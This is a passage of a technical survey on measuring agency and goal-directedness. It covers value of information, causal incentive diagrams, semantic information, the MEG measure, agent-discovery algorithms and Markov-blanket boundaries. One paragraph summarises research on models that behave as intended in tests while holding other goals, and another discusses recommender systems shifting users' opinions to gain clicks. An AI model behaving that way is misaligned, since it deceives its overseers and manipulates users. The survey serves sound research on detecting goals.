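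If R₀ is ½, the left side is 1 − H(p), which gives the same curve as the two switches. A sensor that provides 0.53 bits can't raise the reward above 0.9, whether the robot uses a simple rule or a neural network with billions of parameters. Majumdar and colleagues extend the limit to several steps and use it to compare sensors. If a robot with one sensor earns more reward than the limit for another sensor, the first sensor must be better for that task.

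The limit can be loose. If D is up one time in ten and the agent's reading is wrong one time in ten, the reading provides 0.21 bits. The formula allows a reward of 1 and the rate-reward curve allows 0.96, but the best the agent can do with this reading is 0.9. Irrelevant information also raises the limit. An agent that sees every coin except the one it bets on has 9 bits, so the formula allows it to win every time, although it can only guess. To avoid this, we have to leave the other nine coins out of the state S, which means deciding in advance what is relevant.

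All of these calculations require someone to specify a reward. They also describe the information that the best possible policy needs for a task, so an agent may carry much more than that.

### The value of seeing a variable

Decision theorists measure the benefit of information directly in reward. Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. It is the increase in the best attainable expected reward when an agent sees a variable X before acting, in addition to whatever else it observes, O:

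value of seeing X = max over π(a|o,x) of E[U] − max over π(a|o) of E[U]

Here U is the reward, or utility, and each maximum covers the policies that can use the variables shown.

A tenth of a bit can be worth more than a full bit. Suppose that each winter night a pipe in an empty house has a 1.3% chance of bursting and causing $10,000 of damage. The owner can prevent this by shutting off the water, which costs $200. If she can't predict a burst, her best choice is to leave the water on, and her expected loss is $130. If an alarm sounds before every burst and at no other time, she can shut the water off only when it sounds, and her expected cost falls to 0.013 × $200 = $2.60. The alarm is therefore worth $127.40 a night, although it provides only H(0.013) = 0.10 bits. Suppose she can also win $10 by correctly guessing a fair coin toss. Seeing the coin first would give her 1 bit but raise her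 expected winnings by only $5, from $5 to $10.

The number of bits does limit their value, but the limit is proportional to the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Majumdar and colleagues' formula implies that a tenth of a bit can raise the expected reward by at most 19% of that difference, which is about $1,860 for the pipe and $1.90 for the bet.

An observation has no value unless it can change the decision. If shutting off the water were free, the owner would do it every night and the alarm would be worthless, though it would still provide 0.10 bits. The value of two observations together also need not equal the sum of their separate values, because synergy occurs in reward as well as in information. If the world had two switches, D₁ and D₂, each set by a fair coin toss, and the light's state were D₁ xor D₂ xor A, then seeing only one switch would be worth nothing to an agent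 that wants darkness, but seeing both would be worth ½.

To calculate these values, we need a complete decision model: the possible actions, the probabilities, the rewards and whatever else the agent can see. We also give up the common scale that made mutual information attractive, because a dollar to the owner of the house can't be compared with a gram of sugar to an ant.

### When observing or controlling can have value

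A causal diagram alone can sometimes show that an observation is worthless, without any probabilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. For a diagram with a single decision and a variable X that the decision doesn't affect, the test is as follows:

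1. Add an arrow from X to the decision, as if the agent could see X.
2. Find the utility nodes that the decision can affect.
3. Check whether X is still connected to any of them once the decision and the agent's other observations are known.

In the third step, a known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain or is a common cause. A variable that two arrows on the path point into also blocks it, unless that variable or one of its effects is known. If every path is blocked, X has no value. Everitt and colleagues prove that the test can't be improved, because whenever a path remains open, seeing X helps for some probabilities and rewards. X may still be worthless in a particular case, as when the world's switch is always down.

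In their example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and hence the grade, while gender affects none of these. Seeing the high school can therefore improve the prediction, but seeing gender can't. Even if the system never sees an applicant's race, its best prediction may respond to race through the high school.

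The value of control is the corresponding measure for changing a variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) quotes Shachter and Heckerman's definition of it as the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable optimally. In the staircase example with a fair coin, a wizard who always puts the world's switch down is worth ½, the same as being able to see the switch.

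Controlling a variable can have value only if a path of arrows leads from it to the utility. The path may pass through the agent's observations, except those that the test above shows to be useless. Everitt and colleagues prove that this graphical test is also exact.

The 2019 paper distinguishes the value of setting a variable to a constant from the value of controlling its distribution, because the two can differ when a path runs through an observation. Suppose the agent sees D through a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. Fixing the reading at "up" would not help, but making it accurate would raise the reward from 0.9 to 1.

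The wizard may control things that the agent can't. Everitt and colleagues define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, to predict what an agent will try to change. It applies to variables through which the agent's decision can affect its own utility. For example, a system rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends might influence users' opinions, because people with certain opinions click more. To isolate this effect, they consider how often a user would click on the usual posts if the user held the opinions that a different selection of posts would have produced.

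### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that didn't depend on a reward chosen by an observer. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence. To find it, they remove some of the system's information and see what happens:

1. Separate the system X from its environment Y, and choose a time span τ and the joint probabilities p(x,y) of their starting states.
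2. Choose a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of its state, because a living thing can occupy only a tiny share of the arrangements open to its atoms.
3. Let system and environment run, and calculate the viability.
4. Replace p(x,y) with p(x)p(y) and run them again under the same laws. Each part starts with the same probabilities as before, but the system's state no longer says anything about the environment. The loss of viability is the value of the information.
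5. Repeat this with partial scrambling. Sort the environment's states into groups, and let the system keep only the information about which group the state belongs to.
6. Among the groupings that leave viability unchanged, find the one that preserves the least mutual information. That amount is the semantic information.

They first explain the procedure with everyday examples. If we swapped rocks between fields, the rocks wouldn't crumble any sooner. If we moved birds that had hidden food to unfamiliar forests, more of them would starve, because their memories would no longer match the locations of the food.

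In the worked model, food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and can eat the food from one place away. It knows exactly where the food is, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food's location. But it doesn't need to distinguish the three middle places, because it can reach the food in any of them without moving. Merging those three places leaves groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the semantic information is 1.37 bits, or 59% of the total. Scrambling all 2.32 bits raises the entropy of the agent's state after five steps by 22.1 bits.

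The value of information can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled its information. The amount of semantic information is still positive, because those bits affect survival, even though they reduce it. An agent can also have more than one set of bits that could count as the meaningful ones. For example, if it knows of two food sources but has time to reach only one, it can lose its information about either one without harm.

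### The measures on the staircase

Suppose darkness gives the agent a reward of 1 and also keeps it alive, and the viability function is the probability of darkness, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow. The agent copies a reading of D, and that reading may contain errors.

| D is up | Reading errors | I(D;A) | Least information for the same reward | Value of the reading | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
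| Half the time | None | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Half the time | One in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.4 | 0.53 bits |
| One time in ten | None | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.1 | 0.47 bits |
| One time in ten | One in ten | 0.21 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0.21 bits |

In the last row, the agent does no better than if it never touched its switch, so its reading has no value and its reward requires no information. But after scrambling, the agent still raises the switch 18% of the time, now regardless of D, and the probability of darkness falls from 90% to 76%. Semantic information is the information this agent's survival depends on, given how it behaves. A different agent might survive equally well without it.

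### A simulation of foragers

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated forager looking for food on a two-dimensional plane. The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel and dies when it runs out. It picks up any food within a distance r and detects food within a distance R, set to 4r. When it detects food, it turns towards it and keeps going in a straight line until it reaches some. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

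Sowinski and colleagues added a random error, spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, to the sensor's reading of the food's direction. Each detection then provides log₂(1/η) bits about that direction. They simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, and every forager started with a half-full tank.

A small error has almost no effect, because the forager only has to pass within a distance r of the food. For food at the edge of its sensing range, it can be wrong by up to arcsin(r/R) = 14.5° in either direction and still collect it. The threshold is therefore

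log₂ π − log₂ arcsin(r/R) = 3.6 bits per detection

with the angle in radians. Above the threshold, lifetimes formed a plateau. Below it they fell steeply, and each bit made the most difference near the threshold. A completely blind forager lives for (s₀/μ)/(1 − v/v*), where s₀ is its initial fuel, μ the rate at which it burns fuel, v its speed and v* the speed at which it would find enough food by chance to live indefinitely. In the main simulation this is 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts without refuelling.

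The threshold stayed in the same place when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or let it search by random walks instead of straight lines. The formula predicts this because it contains only the two distances. But the formula is for the worst case, when food is at the edge of the sensing range. When food is at a distance of 2r, the forager can be off by 30°, so 2.6 bits are enough.

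The plateau is also not perfectly flat, because a forager that heads slightly the wrong way travels slightly farther. For an accurate sensor, each additional bit cuts the extra distance to about a quarter of what it was. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition allows no loss of viability, so applied strictly it would count every bit as meaningful, and a perfect sensor provides infinitely many because direction is continuous. The figure of 3.6 bits therefore depends on treating a very small loss of viability as zero.

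### Choosing what counts as survival

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as "endogenously defined", in contrast to a utility function that comes from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, but they defend it as less arbitrary than a utility function because it applies to any physical system and because an agent must usually continue to exist to achieve anything else.

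The result still depends on how survival is measured and over what time span. Negative entropy gives the same score to an agent that always keeps the light off and one that always keeps it on, even if light is fatal. Over one minute, scrambling a bird's memory of its food stores would hardly affect its survival, so those memories would contain little or no semantic information.

Survival is also a narrow goal. If we scrambled thermostat readings across different houses, the rooms would become too hot or too cold, but the thermostats would last about as long. The readings therefore have little or no semantic information for the thermostats, although they matter to the residents. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a variant for such cases, which measures how a device's observations of a system help that system survive. Their example is an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood sugar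 and delivers insulin.

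## Predictive gain from modelling a system as an agent

Suppose two staircases have the same light and switches. On the first, a person who wants darkness checks the world's switch every evening and sets the agent's switch to match. On the second, a wire makes the agent's switch copy the world's. Both lights are always off. In both cases A = D, so when D is a fair coin toss, the switches share 1 bit of information, the outward flow is zero, and the arrow from the agent's switch to the light has a strength of 1 bit. Intervening on a single variable doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If someone moves the world's switch, the agent's switch follows, and if someone holds the agent's switch in place, the light responds in the same way on both staircases.

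Yet most people would say that the person is trying to keep the stairs dark and the wire isn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett judges such claims by how well they predict behaviour. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he describes the intentional stance as attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. He calls any system for which this works an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

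*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room at 20 °C" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

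### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. This policy assumes nothing about the system except its goal and how well it does.
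2. For each of these policies, calculate the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actual actions.
3. Take the highest of these averages and subtract the average for a guess that makes all actions equally likely.

In symbols,

MEG = max over m of the average of Σ [ log₂ m(a|o) − log₂ (1/k) ]

where m is one of the policies from step 1, the sum covers all the system's decisions, and k is the number of possible actions in each. For a single decision, these policies have the form

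m(a|o) = e^(β·E[U|a,o]) / Σ e^(β·E[U|a′,o])

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The number β measures how reliably the policy chooses better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the best policy. Because the calculation tries every value of β, a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The policy that also does so 80% of the time predicts it best, and the score is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.)

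In the staircase example, let darkness have utility 1 and light utility 0. Each policy from step 1 then matches the world's switch with some fixed probability. For both the person and the wire, the best prediction is that the switches always match, so the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit.

| World's switch is up | Agent's switch | I(D;A) | MEG for darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Copies D | 1 bit | 1 bit |
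| Half the time | Copies D, with one error in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Half the time | Always opposite to D | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Half the time | Always down | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One time in ten | Copies D | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| One time in ten | Always down | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The two measures differ when D is biased because MEG compares its predictions with a uniform guess, not with how often the system takes each action. In the last row, the agent's switch might be rusted in place. Its position carries no information about D, but MEG is still 0.53 bits because the hypothesis that the agent wants darkness predicts that position better than a uniform guess does.

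In the third row the light is always on, the worst possible result for someone who wants darkness, yet the score is 1 bit. The best prediction comes from a negative β, which describes a policy that favours worse actions. MacDermott and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always failing by accident is as unlikely as always succeeding. As a result, MEG doesn't distinguish wanting darkness from wanting light, though they mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

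They prove three general properties:

- Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged.
- MEG is zero for a policy that chooses uniformly at random. It can't exceed the sum of log₂ k over all decisions, which it reaches if the policy is the only best or the only worst one.
- MEG is zero if the system's actions can't affect the utility.

By the third property, if the bulb burns out, the scores of both the person and the wire drop to zero, even if their switches still match the world's.

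### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, researchers choose the variables it might concern, and MEG is the highest score that any utility depending on those variables achieves. If the light is the only variable, there are only three possibilities: a preference for darkness, a preference for light, or indifference.

Leaving a variable out of the utility can hide a goal. Suppose the person asks a visitor each evening whether to have the light on or off, and does what the visitor says. If the visitor chooses each half the time, the person's MEG for the light alone is zero, because the light is on as often as it would be if she chose at random. If the utility can also depend on the visitor's request, her MEG is 1 bit.

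The measure becomes meaningless if the utility can depend on too much. If it can depend on the positions of both switches, every deterministic rule gets the maximum score, because each rule maximises a utility that is 1 when the rule is followed and 0 otherwise. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards variables other than the system's own actions. They say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

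Another theorem covers goals reached through intermediate steps. Suppose the person wants the stairs dark only so that a baby can sleep, and her switch affects the baby only through the light. Her MEG for the light is then at least as high as her MEG for the baby's sleep. Researchers can therefore find evidence of a distant goal without tracing the effects of actions all the way to it.

### Experiments beside a cliff

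MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. 30% of the time, wind blows it one square further up than it intended. At each step, the agent receives a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

To find MEG for a known utility function, the program adjusts β until the model policy has the same expected utility as the real one. For an unknown utility function, it also adjusts a neural network that assigns a utility to each square. This second search can miss the maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

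The first experiment made the agent's actions more and more random. With 10% random actions, MEG was 2.4 nats for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility the network found (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With 50% random actions, the figures were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 90% they were both below 0.1. The gap at 10% is surprisingly large. This may be because the agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas the model policies make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward. The actual reward would then predict the agent's behaviour poorly, even though the agent nearly always acts to maximise it.

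The second experiment used optimal policies but enlarged the goal from one square to several.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 nats | 34.3 nats |
| 2 squares | 21.4 nats | 32.1 nats |
| 3 squares | 16.8 nats | 33.6 nats |
| 4 squares | 18.9 nats | 35.4 nats |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the actual reward falls as the goal gets easier, because when more policies succeed, success is weaker evidence of a goal, though their figures rise slightly at the last step. The other column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, which makes it look strongly directed towards those squares alone. In the first row, the network's score is lower than the actual reward's, so the search probably missed the best utility. If a search can miss a goal as simple as one square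 on a small grid, a low score for a complicated system isn't good evidence that it has no goal.

### Agent or device?

If A = D on 30 evenings, MEG adds up to 30 bits, which is overwhelming evidence against random behaviour. But random behaviour was never a plausible explanation for the wire. The usual alternative to a goal is a simple mechanical rule, and Orseau and colleagues compare goals with such rules directly.

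One way to judge whether a system is an agent is to compare two hypotheses that have equal prior probability. The first is that the system is a device, which follows some rule from inputs to outputs. The second is that it is an agent, which usually takes the best action for some goal. The predictions of each hypothesis are an average over many possible rules or goals, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

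The test system was a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is a device, its next move depends on its last move and what is in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability under each hypothesis, so a lower number means a better prediction.

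| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

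For the fifth path, the agent model allows the goal to change occasionally. If the goal can't change, the agent model's figure is 92.1, and the comparison favours the device hypothesis. For the random path, the device hypothesis has a probability of 92%, although neither hypothesis predicts that path well.

We can apply the same formulas to the staircase. Suppose D is up on ten evenings and down on ten, and the agent's switch always matches it. The device hypothesis has a separate unknown response to each position of D, so it gives these actions a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The agent hypothesis has only one unknown error rate, whether the goal is darkness or light, and gives them 1/21. The probability that the system is an agent is therefore 121/(121 + 21) = 85%, and after a hundred evenings it is 96%. These figures are the same for the wire as for the person. They also depend on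 the list of devices. If the only device on it were "copy D with an unknown error rate", the probability would be 50%, however long we watched.

A richer list of devices creates a different problem for the comparison. Orseau and colleagues note that if a device can be any computer program, one of those programs plans how to reach a goal. The agent hypothesis's advantage over the device hypothesis is then at most the length of that planner's description. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

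### Rewiring the light

Suppose an electrician changes both staircases so that the light is on when the switches agree. The person notices that the stairs are lit and starts putting her switch in the opposite position to the other one. The wire keeps copying the other switch, so its light stays on.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent. By its definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. The paper objects that Orseau and colleagues' method could misclassify such a rock, because the method considers only what a system actually does. It adds that the method works poorly when there are few possible behaviours, since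 "copy D" is already as short as any description of a goal.

To represent adaptation in a causal diagram, they give every variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. For the staircase, the diagram is:

```
D → A,  D → Y,  A → Y      the switches and the light
rule(D) → D                how often the world's switch is up
rule(A) → A                how the agent's switch responds to D
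rule(Y) → Y                how the light depends on the switches
rule(Y) → rule(A)          for the person, but not for the wire
```

An intervention on a mechanism has to last long enough for the system to learn about it. If the electrician secretly changed the wiring for a single evening, the person would copy D as usual, the light would come on, and her behaviour would match the wire's.

### From experiments to agents

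Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds the agents in a system from the results of such experiments:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold everything else fixed, change the first variable and see whether the second one responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. For each arrow from rule(W) to rule(V), stop W from affecting anything else. If rule(V) still responds to rule(W), then W matters for its own sake and not just as a means.
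3. Now stop V from affecting anything else. If rule(V) no longer responds, it was adapting because of V's effects.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities linked by such arrows belong to the same agent.

If the person wants darkness for its own sake, the arrow from rule(Y) to rule(A) passes both checks, so the algorithm labels her switch as a decision and the light as her utility. If she wants darkness only so that the baby can sleep, she stops caring about the wiring once the baby moves to another room. The arrow then fails the first check, and the algorithm labels the baby's sleep as the utility instead.

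The second check excludes accidental connections. If the electrician's work on the light always crossed the wires behind the agent's switch, the copying rule would change too. But it would change even if the switch had no effect on the light, so the copying isn't a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two are especially demanding: every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. The method also fails in some cases that matter in practice. It treats a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they share a utility, and it misses an agent that can influence its own utility only through the way another agent adapts to its policy.

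The algorithm can also correct mistaken diagrams. In their work on incentives, Everitt and colleagues considered a system that recommends posts. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the model is trained on past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the model and therefore the system's policy. By their criterion, the system may still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

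### Does the maker count?

An existing thermostat fails the test because, if someone modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if its designers had known about the modification, they would have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. By the same reasoning, the wire is an agent when counted together with an electrician who installed it to keep the stairs dark, and so are most systems trained by reinforcement learning when counted together with their training process. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy no longer changes once training ends.

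The distinction is less clear for a system whose maker prepared it for changes. A relay that detected how the light was wired and reversed the copied signal when necessary would keep the stairs dark under both arrangements, and so would a fixed policy that was trained on both and could tell them apart. A third arrangement might defeat either system, but the person would probably adapt to it too. An experimenter can test only a limited number of changes, so passing the test shows only that a system adapts to those changes. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers the limiting case, showing that an agent which chooses well after every change must encode the causal structure.

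MacDermott and colleagues see the earlier method's yes-or-no answer as a weakness, and they suggest that MEG could be extended to interventions. The staircase shows that it matters how this is done.

| | Original wiring | New wiring | Each half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs are dark, person | Always | Always | Always |
| Stairs are dark, wire | Always | Never | Half the time |
| MEG for darkness, person | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
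| MEG for darkness, wire | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If we calculate MEG separately for each wiring, the wire scores 1 bit in both the first, where it always produces darkness, and the second, where it always prevents it. Its score falls to zero only when we use a single value of β for both wirings.

### Is there a fact about the goal?

All of these methods depend on the choice of variables. If we left the agent's switch out of the diagram with the baby, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm would label the light as the decision. MacDermott and colleagues object that we can also draw the same system without any mechanisms, and then the algorithm finds no agent. Every system has a goal if we have enough freedom in how we describe it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a rock, which could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

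*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of its counterexamples are weak. In one, a mouse is in a maze without cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. In another, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In both cases every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is zero, which is the right answer because the behaviour provides no evidence of a goal.

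Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat. The experiment with the enlarged goal region has this problem, since the agent looked more strongly directed towards the nearest squares than towards the whole rewarded region. Changing the situation can help, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

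Other agents add a further difficulty because one agent's best move can depend on what another will do, as when two mice race for the same cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. They recommend observing how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with several agents.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that MEG is relative to a set of candidate goals but argues that this is an advantage, because it makes the interpretation explicit. This is a fair defence of MEG as a measure of how well a goal fits behaviour, but it doesn't show that the best-fitting goal is the system's own. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be separated even in principle, since a system usually has many interpretations as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*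 (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of consistency. A system passes if we can read its internal states as beliefs about hidden facts, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs and a goal.

### Ability, willingness and hidden goals

A low score can also mean that a system lacks ability. Suppose the person has poor eyesight and misreads the world's switch one time in ten. If we record only D, her MEG for darkness is 0.53 bits. If we also record her reading of the switch, her MEG is 1 bit, because she always makes the best choice given that reading.

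*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates goal-directedness from capability by defining it as a model's propensity to use its capabilities for a given goal. It estimates the model's capabilities from subtasks, then checks whether the model fully uses them in a larger task that requires gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. The method needs a known goal, so it can't discover one that the model pursues without being asked.

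A system's behaviour can also fit a goal it doesn't have. If the person on the stairs wants light but keeps them dark while her landlord is watching, the landlord sees behaviour that perfectly fits a goal of darkness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success in tests is becoming a weaker sign that a model has the intended goals, because a capable model with other goals may cooperate when doing so serves those goals. It therefore examines internal representations as well as behaviour.

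It can also be hard to identify a system's goal by inspecting its internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They argue that networks can encode the same goal in many different ways. But their networks classified data points and did not act on an environment, so the result is weak evidence about agents.

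### The cost of finding out

Orseau and colleagues' comparison needs a record of behaviour and a model of the environment. MEG also requires researchers to know or test what other policies would achieve, so they can't calculate it from observations alone. Kenton and colleagues' method takes the most work, because researchers must change how the world works and wait for the system to adapt. One successful experiment is enough to show that the person responds to the wiring, but we would have to try every possible wiring to show that the wire never would. With two switches, the light can depend on them in 2⁴ = 16 ways. With ten, the number of ways is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits.

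## Finding where an agent begins and ends

Every measure so far needs someone to decide which variables belong to the agent. This is easy on the staircase, but a biologist studying a bacterial mat, or an engineer with thousands of unlabelled signals, has to find the agents first. They can't try every possibility because, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. That is about a million for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100.

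Researchers have therefore looked for properties that distinguish an agent's boundary from an arbitrary one. One idea is that the inside and outside of an agent should affect each other only through its senses and actions.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system independent. Researchers who apply blankets to living things, most of them following the neuroscientist Karl Friston, divide all variables into four groups. Internal variables M are inside the system and external variables E are outside it. The blanket between them consists of sensory variables S, which carry influence inward, and active variables A, which carry it outward. The blanket condition is

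I(M;E|S,A) = 0

For a thermostat, the room is external, the sensor's reading is sensory, the stored setting is internal and the heater's state is active.

If all four groups refer to the same moment, this condition is too strict for anything with a memory. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, point out that it implies I(M;E) ≤ I(M;S,A), so an agent's internal state can't share more information with the world than it shares with the agent's current senses and actions. Suppose a sleeping bird remembers which of eight trees it hid a nut in. Its memory and the forest share 3 bits, but its closed eyes and still wings carry none of them, so the condition fails by 3 bits. The condition also stays the same if we swap the internal and external variables, so it doesn't identify which side is the agent.

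### Leakage in and out

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, avoids both problems by comparing each moment with the next. He wanted a definition that would cover cell membranes, garden fences and national borders, and he describes such a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". With primes for the next time step, he measures two kinds of leakage:

infiltration = average over time of I(M′,A′; E | M,A,S)
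exfiltration = average over time of I(S′,E′; M | S,A,E)

Infiltration is how much knowing the state of the outside world helps us predict the system's next internal state and action when we already know its current internal state, action and senses. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Both are zero for the sleeping bird, because neither its memory nor the nut changes. Critch also allows other ways of combining the time steps, such as taking the maximum.

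For example, suppose a thermostat stores one bit, and a radio transmitter nearby sends a random bit every minute. One time in ten, the transmitted bit overwrites the stored one without passing through the sensor. Infiltration is then 0.05 bits per minute. If the transmitter is on for only one minute in every hour, the average falls below 0.001 bits per minute, but the maximum is still 0.05.

No physical system has zero leakage, because some heat, vibration or radiation gets through any wall. Leakage can also come from how often researchers record the data. Suppose a room's state changes at random every second, the sensor shows it one second later, and the thermostat's memory copies the reading a second after that. The same thermostat has zero infiltration if the data are recorded every second, but 1 bit per entry if they are recorded every two seconds, because the room's state then reaches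 the memory between entries.

Infiltration also limits how well we can describe a system as making its own decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as any rule that gives the probabilities of M′ and A′ from M, A and S alone. The smallest error such a rule can achieve, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the system's true behaviour, is exactly the infiltration. His definition of a living system also requires it to act in ways that keep its boundary and its decision rule intact. Material can cross a boundary without violating it, as when two single-celled paramecia open up to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule.

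In a comment on the definition, Scott Garrabrant, who has developed related models of agents, agreed with most of it but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and sensory parts. A swinging door, for example, belongs to both if the wind and the resident both push it. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more. Garrabrant found this too approximate.

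### Searching unlabelled data

A program can look for such boundaries in a record of unlabelled measurements. One method has five steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount ε of remaining mutual information between inside and outside.
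4. If the test fails, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Within each cluster, label the variables as sensory, active or internal. Everything else is external.

In simulations with simple controllers that share an environment, this method makes three kinds of mistake. The first is that it merges agents that interact, because each one's behaviour depends on the other's and neither passes the test alone. When a test fails, the program forms fewer, larger clusters, so the agents soon end up in the same one.

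It also counts agents that behave identically as one. If several solar panels turn with the sun in the same way, each panel's state reveals all the others', even if they are miles apart, so the group passes the test as a single agent. No method based on observation alone could do much better with this data, but an experimenter who shaded one panel would see the others keep turning. The interventions in Kenton and colleagues' method can reveal such differences, but they require access to the system.

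The third mistake is to misclassify variables that rarely change. A smoke alarm that sounds one day in a thousand has an entropy of 0.011 bits, so its mutual information with any other variable can't exceed that. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, the program would treat the alarm as independent of the fire. A longer record makes the estimates more reliable but doesn't raise this limit.

The first two steps can already go wrong in the two-switch example. If the agent copies D exactly, the light never changes, so the program discards the light, the one variable the agent controls. It then puts the agent's switch in the same cluster as the world's switch, because the two share 1 bit. If the agent tosses a coin instead, no two of the three variables share any information, so the program has no basis for grouping any of them.

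Missing variables cause similar errors. Two strangers who open their umbrellas at the same moments look like parts of one agent if the record doesn't include the rain. And if an agent learns during the recording, the data mix its old and new behaviour.

### Measures of self-determination

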